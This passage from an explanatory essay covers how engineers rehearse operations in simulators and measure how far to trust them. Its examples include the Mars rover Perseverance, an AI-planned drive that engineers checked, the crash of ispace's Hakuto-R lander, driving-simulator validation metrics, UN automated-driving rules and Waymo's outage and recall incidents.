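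Planners sometimes don't know where a drive will start. On sols 407 to 409, they had to prepare each new drive before they knew where the last one had ended. The rover might have reached its goal, never left the start, or gone around an obstacle. The planners sent the old route again with new waypoints at the end, and the rover resumed from the last leg it had recorded. It drove 699.9 metres in three sols.

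Errors in the rover's estimate of its position also built up on such drives until people had to correct them. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* reports that Perseverance can now determine its own location.

The Onboard Planner can also change the timing, starting an activity early if the previous one finishes ahead of time or delaying it if a motor is still too cold. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, explain that SSim simulates this rescheduling but has to use predicted temperatures and battery charge. The actual schedule can therefore differ greatly from the simulated one.

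Planners deal with this by giving activities time windows and rules about their order. For example, a photograph of the rover's new surroundings has to come after the drive. When the Onboard Planner was new, the team also limited how far activities could move, which reduced the number of possible schedules. By 25 September 2025, the rover had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, with 10,688 rounds of onboard scheduling. Chien says no anomaly had forced the team to go back to fixed schedules. This is good evidence that a team can send a plan safely without predicting exactly how it will unfold.

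### Checking a route planned by an AI model

In December 2025, JPL used the same kind of rehearsal to check two drives that an AI model had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude chose the waypoints from satellite images and slope data. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

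The drivers made a few small changes before sending the plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, they adjusted the route through a narrow corridor because pictures from the ground, which Claude had not received, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly. Checking 500,000 variables cannot replace this kind of review, because they could all look normal if the map leaves out the sand.

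The two drives show that the process can work, but they give little evidence of how reliable Claude's routes are. In the mission's first year and a half, 15 of the rover's 163 attempted drives ended in an unexpected fault. At that rate, two drives in a row would both succeed 82% of the time.

### What a clean rehearsal is worth

How much a team should trust a clean rehearsal depends on the flaws that the simulator can represent and on how often it raises false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, 5% of plans are unsafe, which here means that they will fail. The simulator can represent 70% of the flaws and catches 90% of those. It also wrongly flags 10% of the safe plans. If each unsafe plan has one flaw, 10,000 plans give these results:

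| Rehearsal result | Unsafe plans | Safe plans | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 185 | 8,550 | 2.1% |
| Flagged | 315 | 950 | 24.9% |
| All plans | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |

A clean rehearsal reduces the risk from 5% to about 2.1%. Of the 185 unsafe plans that pass, 35 have flaws that the simulator could have caught, and 150 have flaws that it cannot represent. If the simulator caught every flaw it can represent, the risk would still be about 1.7%. If it instead represented 90% of the flaws and still caught 90% of those, the risk would be about 1.1%.

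About three in four flagged plans are safe. Cancelling every flagged plan would discard many safe ones, so it makes sense to find out why the simulator flagged each one.

The acceptable risk depends on how bad a failure would be. If a successful operation is worth 1 unit and a failed one loses 30, it is worth going ahead if the risk of failure is below 1 in 31, or about 3.2%. The team should therefore cancel an unrehearsed plan with a 5% risk, but can go ahead after a clean rehearsal. If a failure loses 100 units, the risk has to be below about 1%, and a clean run on this simulator isn't enough, even with perfect detection.

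### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japan time. It had simulated the landing many times, but the simulations did not adequately cover the route the lander took.

The original landing site was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. SpaceNews reports that ispace later chose a site inside Atlas Crater to get the most benefit from the mission for itself and its customers. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) says the change came after the February 2021 critical design review, a major check of the completed design. The new route crossed the crater's rim.

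ispace reconstructed the landing from flight data:

1. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres up. At first, the height that its software estimated from inertial measurements agreed with the readings from its laser rangefinder.
2. It passed over the rim, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres. The rangefinder correctly measured a sudden increase in height.
3. The gap between the reading and the estimate was larger than the software allowed. The software treated the rangefinder as faulty and rejected its readings from then on.
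4. The estimated height reached zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown.
5. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second.

The last figure fits the height. An object that falls 5 kilometres in the Moon's gravity reaches about 127 metres per second.

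The filter that rejected the readings had a sensible purpose, which was to keep a broken rangefinder from misleading the lander. A simplified version with invented heights shows how it could cause the crash. Here the software rejects any reading that differs from its estimate by more than 1 kilometre:

| Moment | Rangefinder reading, which is correct (km) | Software's estimate (km) | Does the software accept the reading? |
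|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rim | 6.0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Just after the rim | 8.9 | 5.9 | No |
| Later in the descent | 6.0 | 3.0 | No |
| Supposed landing | 3.0 | 0 | No |

Only an accepted reading can correct the estimate, so the 3-kilometre gap remains. The real lander's final error was about 5 kilometres. ispace did not explain the other 2 kilometres, but some of that difference may be drift, which builds up in an inertial estimate when nothing corrects it.

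ispace concluded that its simulations "did not adequately incorporate the lunar environment on the navigation route". Its simulator could probably have represented the flaw. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, says that the descent simulations used real terrain data and that ispace had tested extensively for the earlier site. A run with the rim in the right place should have produced the same jump in the readings, and then a simulated lander hovering far above the ground. Engineers could have made the filter more tolerant near the rim, or given the software a map of the ground so that it would expect the drop.

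The American company Draper wrote the landing software, but ispace accepted the blame and linked the failure to the requirements it had given Draper. As in Ariane 5's inertial units, a software safeguard against broken hardware became dangerous on a different route.

### False confidence after a clean run

ispace planned to improve the software and simulate more situations for its next landing. That lander also crashed, in June 2025, for a different reason. ispace (2025) traced the crash to the laser rangefinder's hardware and ruled out the landing software. Valid readings came too late for the lander to slow down enough. Moon Monday reports that the rangefinder was a different model from the first mission's, because the supplier had stopped making the earlier one. ispace thinks that it either deteriorated in flight or was less capable than expected. Simulations that assumed a rangefinder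 working as specified would have shown a normal landing, however many times ispace ran them.

Repeated rehearsal can also make a plan look safer than it is. If planners change a flagged plan until the warning disappears, they may remove the flaw or only move it to a part of the operation that the simulator represents badly. In the example with 10,000 plans, suppose they revise every flagged plan until it passes, but half of the changes to unsafe plans only hide the flaw. About 340 unsafe plans, or 3.4% of the total, would then go ahead after passing their final rehearsal. Planners can reduce this risk by finding out what caused a warning before they change the plan.

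Even a simulator that runs the real flight software can miss faults. On sol 390, Perseverance's software reset itself mid-drive because an internal message arrived at a moment when the program had no response to it. Engineers had already found tens of fatal bugs by running random commands in SSim, but not this one. A deterministic simulator repeats the same order of events each time, so it is poorly suited to finding faults that depend on unusual timing.

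Perseverance can tolerate more surprises than a lander because it can stop and wait. When the reset happened, the rover stopped, and its team found a way around the bug and resumed driving within days. It also stopped safely when its wheels slipped too much on a sand ripple that it had crossed without trouble four months earlier. A lander in its final descent can't wait, because it burns fuel even to hover. The same 2.1% risk after a clean rehearsal could delay a rover by a day but destroy a lander.

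A team can make a clean result harder to misread by recording what the rehearsal covered, including the software version, route, terrain map and range of conditions. If any of these changes before the operation, the team needs to run the rehearsal again. For ispace, a record listing the plain of Lacus Somniorum as the terrain would have shown that the result did not apply to Atlas Crater.

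## Measuring how well a simulator predicts reality

A rehearsal record shows which conditions a team simulated, but not how accurate the predictions were. Measuring their accuracy requires running the same case in the simulator and in reality and comparing the results.

### Verification, validation and acceptance

Verification checks that the simulator's code correctly solves the equations its designers chose, and it needs no real vehicle. For example, an object that falls for one second without air resistance drops 4.905 metres. The step-by-step formulas given earlier for a vehicle's motion place the object 49 centimetres too low with steps of 0.1 seconds, 4.9 centimetres with steps of 0.01 and half a centimetre with steps of 0.001. The error shrinks in proportion to the step, as it should. If it had stayed at 49 centimetres, the code would contain a mistake.

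The falling-object program would pass this check but fail validation against real data from a falling sheet of paper, because its equations leave out air resistance.

A simulator is accepted when someone with authority decides that its remaining errors are small enough for a stated use. Airline regulators call this qualification, and the US military calls it accreditation. The F-35's simulator received its accreditation years late. Acceptance for one use doesn't carry over to another. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers who test self-driving cars also judge a simulator separately for each use. A simulator may be good enough to test how a car plans and steers but unsuitable for testing its cameras or the timing of its hardware.

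### Error between matched runs

The most direct measure is the difference between a simulated run and a real one with the same software, starting state and events. Engineers often summarise it as the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (simulated − real)² ]

The sum covers *n* matched measurements. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 metres have an average of 2 metres but an RMSE of 2.6 metres.

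The measured error depends heavily on how well the simulated and real runs are matched. If the two recordings of a car travelling at 20 metres per second are misaligned by 0.1 seconds, the car's position will appear wrong by 2 metres even if the simulation is perfect. In a closed loop, a tiny early difference can also cause the software to brake in one run and drive on in the other, after which the error mostly reflects the different decision.

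Real runs of the same test differ from each other. If a car repeats a braking test and stops 0.3 metres from where it stopped before, a simulator that is 0.3 metres off may be as accurate as the test can show. Engineers therefore need to repeat the real run before they attribute the whole difference to the simulator.

### High correlation, missed failures

Another common measure is the correlation coefficient, which shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together and has a maximum of 1. It can be close to 1 even if the simulator misses every failure. In this invented example, a car brakes from 20 metres per second for an obstacle that appears at a different distance each time. The car passes if it stops at least 1 metre short of the obstacle.

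| Test | Simulated gap (m) | Real gap (m) | Simulated result | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 10.5 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 9.0 | 7.4 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.6 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | Pass | Fail |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | Pass | Fail |

The correlation is 0.9998, yet the simulator predicts neither failure. The gaps it predicts are all about 1.5 metres too long, as they would be if the simulated brakes responded 0.075 seconds too early. Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change a correlation, so this kind of error shows up in the average error but not in the correlation.

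Subtracting 1.5 metres from each simulated gap would give the right result in all six tests, but the engineers would then have to check the correction on new tests. Otherwise they would repeat the weakness of the ROAMS ramp test, where the team had chosen the friction coefficient to match the same run they used to evaluate the simulator.

A constant error does much less harm when a team wants an average, because subtracting one simulated average from another cancels it out. The six tests have an average gap of 4.13 metres in reality and 5.67 in simulation. If they are a random sample of operating conditions, the team can simulate 10,000 more cases from the same conditions. If those cases average 5.00 metres, the six tests were evidently easier than usual by about 0.67 metres, and a better estimate of the real average is 4.13 − 0.67, or about 3.5 metres.

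Statisticians call this method control variates. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite the Sim2Val project, which uses it to improve estimates of real-world performance. With enough simulated runs, the method multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r², where *r* is the correlation between simulated and real results. At r = 0.9, 19% of the variance remains, so each real test is as informative as about five without the simulator. Correlation is therefore the right measure for this use, but it is dangerous to rely on it when deciding whether a car is safe.

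### Agreement on pass or fail

For a safety decision, the team needs to know how often simulated and real tests have the same pass or fail result. A single agreement percentage can be misleading. If 5 of 100 real tests fail, a simulator that passes every test agrees with reality 95% of the time but misses all five failures. The team has to count missed failures separately from false alarms, where the simulator fails a test that passes in reality.

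Fremont and colleagues (2020) compared simulated tests with real ones in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used a simulator to generate cases in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a car running the open-source driving software Apollo. They then re-created selected cases with a real car and a dummy pedestrian on a test track in California. Of the re-created cases, 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

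The smallest numbers of runs that give those percentages are:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

With these numbers, the simulator catches five of the six real failures. But the researchers chose which cases to take to the track, and that share depends heavily on the mix of cases. Suppose a company simulates 1,000 ordinary cases and 20 are unsafe. If the same percentages held, about 12 of those 20 would be unsafe in reality, along with about 65 of the 980 that passed, so the simulator would have caught only 16% of the real failures. The true share would probably be much higher, because most ordinary cases are far from the safety limit, but results from selected cases can't show how much higher.

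Small samples add more uncertainty. One failure in 15 runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 32%, at 95% confidence. A team would need about 300 real runs without a failure to show that fewer than 1% of the tests passed in simulation would fail in reality.

The 2020 percentages are mainly of historical interest because they describe one car, one version of its software and LG's SVL simulator, which LG stopped developing at the start of 2022. Later work has not produced a general figure to replace them. *Mind the Gap!* compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulated copy. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite the study in their review as evidence that failures found in simulation may carry over only partially to the physical vehicle.

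In more recent tests, the Delft racing drone's simulator predicted average times better than crashes, and the *UniBYD* robot hand did much worse in reality than in simulation. A simulator can thus predict ordinary performance well but failures poorly, since failures often depend on small errors that matter little in ordinary runs.

Some teams compare simulators with each other, which is much cheaper than testing on a track. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, so disagreement is a useful warning. Two simulators can also share a mistake, which makes agreement weaker evidence. For example, NVIDIA's two simulators produced matching rankings, but that could not show whether the order was right on a real road.

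### Getting the order right

A developer choosing between two versions of a policy may only need to know which is better. A simulator that scores both 10 points too low would still rank them correctly.

Counting the pairs in the wrong order treats a harmless swap like a serious one. Roboticists therefore also use a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all the policies. Here is an example with invented scores:

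| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% |
| B | 55% | 74% |
| C | 30% | 35% |

The simulator wrongly ranks A above B, but their real scores differ by only 4 points. The violations are 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.7 points. If the simulator had scored C at 65%, it would have ranked C, the worst policy, first, and the average violation would have been 37.7 points.

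Even a simulator that ranks systems perfectly can mislead a developer about how much they differ. In the *FetchMan* tests, the simulator correctly predicted that replacing the image-processing network would make the robot worse, but not that the real robot would never complete the task. A developer who accepted the lower simulated score to save computing power would have had a robot that didn't work.

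### Scoring robot policies in generated video

Testing a robot policy in reality takes a robot, a person to reset the objects and a lot of time. Building an accurate simulator for every kitchen or workbench is also slow. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tried a world model instead, one built on its video generator, Veo. The team described the method in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025):

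1. The world model starts from camera images of a real scene.
2. The policy receives the images and chooses the robot's next movements.
3. The world model generates the video that the robot's cameras would record during those movements.
4. The policy receives the new images and continues until the attempt ends.
5. The team scores the generated attempt as it would score a real one.

The team could also edit the starting images to add an unfamiliar object or change the background, which made it easy to test how a policy performs in new surroundings.

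To check the scores, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of its policies on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The generated video correctly predicted the policies' relative performance in both familiar and edited scenes, and which kinds of change would hurt performance most. These trials are much better evidence than the clips in Waymo's announcement of its world model.

The result is about relative performance, so a score of 80% in generated video doesn't imply an 80% chance of success on a real table. There are also too few real trials to check the ranking of policies that perform similarly. If the 1,600 trials are spread evenly, each policy gets 200. A success rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 5 points. If two policies differ by 3 points, neither the video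 nor the real trials can reliably show which is better.

Generated video can also contain errors that favour a bad policy. A world model that has learned mostly from successful grasps may show a cube rising with the gripper when a real cube would have slipped. The ranking of policies may still be correct if this error is equally common for all of them, but a policy that tends to grip too loosely will have its score inflated more than the others. Developers therefore need new real trials when a policy starts to fail in a new way, even if the world model ranked earlier policies correctly.

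### What the research measures

Lambertenghi and colleagues published a survey of the simulation-to-reality gap in October 2026. They searched a database of scientific papers for work on driving systems published since 2018 and found 4,195 results. They removed those without verifiable peer review and screened the rest, which left 235 studies. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the gap and 56 only measured it.

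Many of the studies included some real evidence. The survey counts 132 with a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. But the comparisons were often about whether sensor data looked right or a detector found the same objects, and few reported whether the car passed the same tests:

| What the studies measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or object detection | 107 |
| The driving system's behaviour or path | 96 |
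| Vehicle motion and controls | 37 |
| Safety outcomes of any kind | 34 |
| Pass/fail or disengagement rates, a subset of safety outcomes | 8 |

A study can appear in several rows. Only 61 studies measured at least two of the four main types, including three that measured all four. Another 23 reported no measurements. Seven studies examined how a vehicle estimates its own position, but none treated this as the main part of the gap it addressed. This omission is notable because errors in estimated position contributed to crashes of the Delft drone.

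One type of measurement can't replace another. A difference in sensor data matters to a test if it changes the car's behaviour enough to change the verdict. A more realistic image may leave the car's behaviour unchanged. A small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car only just stops in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies had traced the effect of sensor differences through the car's behaviour to the verdict.

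Researchers have called for collections of matched simulated and real runs, with full tables of passes and failures and separate results for routine and borderline cases. Without that separation, a developer could make any simulator look reliable by adding hundreds of easy cases. Outsiders can't easily compile these results from existing studies, because 188 of 235 studies released no code, data or other materials.

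The counts describe published research and don't measure how accurate industrial simulators are. The survey covers peer-reviewed papers in English and leaves out company reports. During most of the screening, only one reviewer judged each paper, although the three reviewers discussed uncertain cases. These limits could change the totals somewhat but are unlikely to explain why pass/fail comparisons are so rare.

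### What test engineers say

For a July 2026 study, Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. Five of the companies make vehicles. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes, and the researchers grouped the answers into themes.

They identified 13 challenges. Some concerned the simulator, such as the difficulty of reproducing reflections and shadows. Others would remain even if the simulator were perfect. One engineer said that a neural network can behave differently after it is converted to run on the car's smaller computer, so a good result for the development version may not apply to the deployed software. Another described critical failures that appear only occasionally and that testers can't reproduce under the same conditions.

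The practitioners had ways to collect more scenarios and improve simulated images, but no generally effective method for deciding when a system is safe enough. They combined requirements, measurements, accumulated mileage and engineering judgement. Two said they relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear. One pointed out that companies rarely publish results that others can compare.

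Seven of the nine came through the researchers' own contacts, and nobody inspected the companies' tests. The study therefore shows that these problems exist at some companies, but not how common they are. Its findings are consistent with the survey's. A simulator's sensor data can match reality well without helping an engineer decide whether to release a car, and most published measurements don't cover that decision.

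### Fixed limits for airline simulators

Aviation regulators define simulator accuracy in numbers more fully than carmakers do. When the FAA compares a simulator with a flight-test recording of a normal landing, for example, the simulated airspeed must stay within 3 knots of the recording, the pitch angle and angle of attack within 1.5 degrees, and the height within 10 feet or 10%. The simulator's operator repeats such objective tests every year, spread over at least four inspections, because a simulator can stop matching the aircraft as parts wear or software is updated.

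Limits on each quantity would catch the error in the braking example. A simulator would fail the FAA's test if its simulated aircraft was always 30 feet too high near touchdown, even if the simulated height correlated perfectly with the height in the real landing.

This approach works because an airline simulator copies one type of aircraft, which test pilots can fly through a fixed list of manoeuvres. A simulator for self-driving cars also has to reproduce roads, weather, sensors and other people, and no list of recordings could cover all their combinations. The right limit for one driving system might also be wrong for another that depends on different sensors.

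### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving that require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

There are two legal texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, those countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The other text is a Global Technical Regulation for a different group of countries, including the United States. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator,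 each of these countries has to start its own process for turning the text into national rules, and any country that decides it can't do so has to explain why.

Elliot London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, described what the draft of the global text would require. According to London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a manufacturer has to:

- describe each simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator and the programs used with it, and where it applies
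- state its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty
- estimate the numerical errors in its calculations
- compare its results with real tests and explain any differences
- connect the simulation evidence to the safety claims that it supports.

The title of London's article is premature, since neither text takes effect everywhere just because the forum has adopted it. London's company also sells simulators and would benefit from a legal requirement to use good ones. But other sources support the article's main points. An amendment proposed in June required manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

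The rules don't set a required level of simulator accuracy. London says quality must be proportionate to the risk. The rest of the rules take the same approach. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use.

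Besides checking documents, authorities may require demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Some of the confirmatory tests may be virtual. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission proposed an explanation that these virtual tests should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. A simulator with only weak evidence of accuracy on icy roads should therefore not be the only check of how a car drives on ice.

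These requirements build on earlier rules. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and brake while a human driver remains responsible, and its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes an annex on the credibility of virtual tests. The annex asks about five properties:

- capability: what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
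- correctness: how sound its data and calculations are
- usability: what training its users need and how well the company manages its use
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the driving system and its operating domain.

Correctness corresponds to verification, accuracy to validation, and fitness for purpose to acceptance. The other two properties matter because even a good simulator produces bad evidence if an engineer loads the wrong tyre data.

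Because there is no numerical limit, a manufacturer could present poor evidence, such as the 0.9998 correlation from the braking example, as proof of accuracy. The manufacturer must explain differences from real tests, which should expose the 1.5-metre error, but only if the manufacturer reports the error and an assessor asks how it affects the verdicts. Assessors will need to know which measure suits which claim.

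Common measures are still under discussion. London mentions a working group at the standards organisation ASAM that is developing ways to quantify simulation quality. In May 2026 a UN workshop considered using the automated-driving text as the basis for virtual testing in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points the participants still had to agree on.

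### Where the real data stop

Real measurements can rule out a bad model only in conditions where the model's predictions differ from the measurements. Two models can match the same data and disagree badly elsewhere. In one invented drone simulator, the air resistance is 2 × *v* newtons at a speed of *v* metres per second. In another it is 0.2 × *v*². All the test flights took place at between 9 and 11 metres per second:

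| Speed (m/s) | First simulator (N) | Second simulator (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 11 | 22 | 24.2 |
| 30 | 60 | 180 |

If the measurements are accurate to about 15%, we can't tell from the test flights which formula is better. At 30 metres per second, though, their predictions differ by a factor of three. A thousand more flights at 10 metres per second wouldn't help us choose between them, but a few at 20 probably would.

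Knowledge of physics can justify some predictions beyond the data. Air resistance on an ordinary drone at these speeds grows roughly with the square of speed, so an engineer would have good reason to prefer the second formula. That reasoning could still fail if the drone's arms began to bend or vibrate at high speed. Engineers have much less theory for predicting how a pedestrian will react to a driverless car or how a neural network will interpret an unfamiliar image.

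Combinations of conditions can also lack real data. Suppose a team tests a car in good conditions and then separately in rain, darkness, heavy traffic, roadworks and low sun. Those five conditions can each be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations, or 24 without the eight that include both darkness and low sun. The team has tested only six of these, so 18 have no real data. Rain and darkness together, for example, can produce headlight reflections on a wet road that neither test included.

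The most dangerous conditions usually have the least data, because nobody wants to create them with a real vehicle. Airline simulators warn users about this in upset training. A simulator for a self-driving car could do the same by listing, with each result, the nearest real tests and the simulator's error in each. For example, it might list 40 matched real runs for a pass on a dry road at 15 metres per second, but none for a pass on black ice at the same speed.

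## Conditions that were left out of the simulator

Engineers who know they have no real runs on black ice can treat a passing result on simulated ice with caution. If the simulator leaves out a condition altogether, they can't tell from the results, which look the same as any others.

Omissions come in three kinds:

- Engineers leave out a known condition. Crater rims were on every map of the Moon, but ispace's simulations did not adequately cover the one on Hakuto-R's route.
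- A known part behaves in an unknown way. A simulator may include a laser rangefinder, for example, while the real one delivers its readings too late.
- Parts interact in a way that nobody considered. Each part behaves just as the simulator predicts, but one affects another through a link that the simulator doesn't have.

David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, cites the control theorist John Doyle's point that simulation makes it easy to demonstrate almost anything if the conditions are idealised enough. For example, the drone's controller looks perfect at a gain of 1 if the simulator leaves out the delay.

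Normal operation can hide problems as well. Csete and Doyle argue in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* that organisms and advanced machines both rely on layers of feedback to cope with uncertain surroundings. The complexity of these layers can stay largely hidden in idealised laboratory settings and everyday use, so a long record of uneventful driving doesn't prove that the simulator included everything important.

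### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out on major roads. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request for confirmation before it proceeds. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

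Testing one car at a time would not show this problem. In an example with invented numbers, each car in a blackout asks for help after an average of 20 minutes of driving. An answer takes 30 seconds of one person's time, and ten people are on duty, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. Let *N* be the number of cars in the blackout and *W* the number stopped for an answer. Once the staff are fully occupied, the backlog grows until new requests arrive only as fast as the staff can answer them:

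(N − W) / 20 = 20

With 500 cars, *W* is 100. At 20 answers a minute, each of those cars is stopped for 100/20 = 5 minutes.

| Cars in the blackout | Length of each stop | Share of cars stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 2% |
| 100 | About 30 seconds | 2% |
| 500 | 5 minutes | 20% |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 60% |

All the cars run the same software. A simulator with one robotaxi would show a 30-second stop no matter how many dark signals the engineers tested. To reproduce the longer stops, it would need to include hundreds of robotaxis sharing one group of remote staff.

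The real jams were probably worse than such a calculation suggests, because a stopped car can also block others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free certain cars first, which may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Smith also speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could lengthen the delays.

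Waymo did not mention simulation in its account, so it is unclear whether the company had simulated a blackout on this scale. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, so experience on real roads could also have given the company false confidence. Yet two people outside Waymo, Smith and Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that allows for overwhelmed remote staff.

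Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional power outages so that they could cross intersections more decisively where the traffic lights are out. In the example, halving the number of requests would shorten the stops for 1,000 cars from 30 minutes to 10.

### Terrain too complex for the settings

Perseverance's self-driving software, AutoNav, had worked well for three years when the rover reached rougher ground on sol 1096, in March 2024. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, reports that several drives then ended early because AutoNav could not find a path within its limits. For the next two months, planners chose the route and sent the rover only as far as they could see was safe. Its 35 drives in that period averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for drives with AutoNav.

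The team had expected trouble earlier, in an area with more boulders than the rover had encountered before, but AutoNav got through it fairly easily.

Engineers knew about rocks and slopes, but AutoNav's settings allowed for a narrower range of terrain than the rover met. The team reviewed the settings and raised the maximum tilt for planned routes from 16 degrees to 20. It also reduced the required clearance under the rover's body from 25 centimetres to 20, after confirming that the extra 5 were unnecessary.

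In August 2024 the rover began climbing towards the crater's rim, and its first two uphill drives stopped short, mainly because of the steep slope. The team ran thousands of simulated drives over varied terrain before raising the planning limit to 24 degrees. AutoNav then found paths again, but over the next few weeks the wheels slipped so much on loose sand that four out of five drives ended early.

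Since landing, AutoNav had used the same table of expected wheel slip, based on tests on Earth and data from Curiosity, an earlier rover. The team prepared several new tables from both rovers' drives on Mars so that it could choose one to match the slip measured nearby.

### Two brakes on one channel

Perseverance's brakes had a different problem. The electronics that control its motors have half as many brake channels as Curiosity's, but the number of brakes fell only from 54 to 41. Some brakes therefore have to share a channel, so they open and close together. This applies to all the motors that drive and steer the wheels. Verma and colleagues explain how the arrangement could cause damage:

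1. A wheel pushes against a rock, and its steering motor stalls.
2. The software has to close the stalled motor's brake, but the motor that shares the channel is still turning. Neither brake can close until that second motor has stopped.
3. Meanwhile, the strain that built up during the stall turns the stalled motor backwards.
4. Both brakes close while the stalled motor is still turning too fast.

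Engineers call this a hard-brake and allow each of these motors five in the whole mission. One steering motor had three within 156 sols, whereas Curiosity's wheel motors had three in total over 2,531 sols. The team stopped driving until it understood the cause.

It then changed nine parameters. The software now usually reacts to a high current before it detects a stall, and it keeps controlling the motor until the brake closes. Driving resumed on sol 1066. Several later incidents that would probably have caused hard-brakes with the old settings did not.

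Each brake and motor worked, but the shared channel let one motor's movement delay another's brake. The rover had driven more than 20 kilometres before its steering motors first faulted, in an area where some rocks were mostly buried and did not move when a wheel pushed them. Until then, normal driving had given the team little reason to suspect a problem.

On sol 1108 engineers found a second fault in the braking. A steering motor had turned about another 100 degrees after the software stopped controlling it. Data from six earlier drives showed similar movements. The software waited 110 milliseconds for a brake to close, a limit inherited from Curiosity, and then released the motor.

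Engineers measured brake closing times on Perseverance's twin rover at JPL. A single brake very probably closed within the limit, but when two shared a channel, the movement of one could delay the other. The fault combined this interaction with a difference in Perseverance's brakes, which used a lower current than Curiosity's. The team raised the wait to 250 milliseconds, based on the longest times measured, and Perseverance began using the new value on sol 1213.

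Verma and colleagues don't describe any pre-landing simulations of the shared brakes. A simulator could have reproduced the faults only if it included the shared channels, because with a separate channel for each brake, every simulated brake would close on time.

### Fixes that did not last

After an incident, engineers know what went wrong and can test a correction, but similar incidents can still follow. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times. In seven cases, all on 18 May, they drove between the cones that closed a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, installed new software between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

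*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a state official said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the company was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

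Neither the recall report nor the news coverage describes how Waymo tested the June software, and the later incidents may have had other causes. We therefore can't conclude that the fix passed in simulation and failed on the road.

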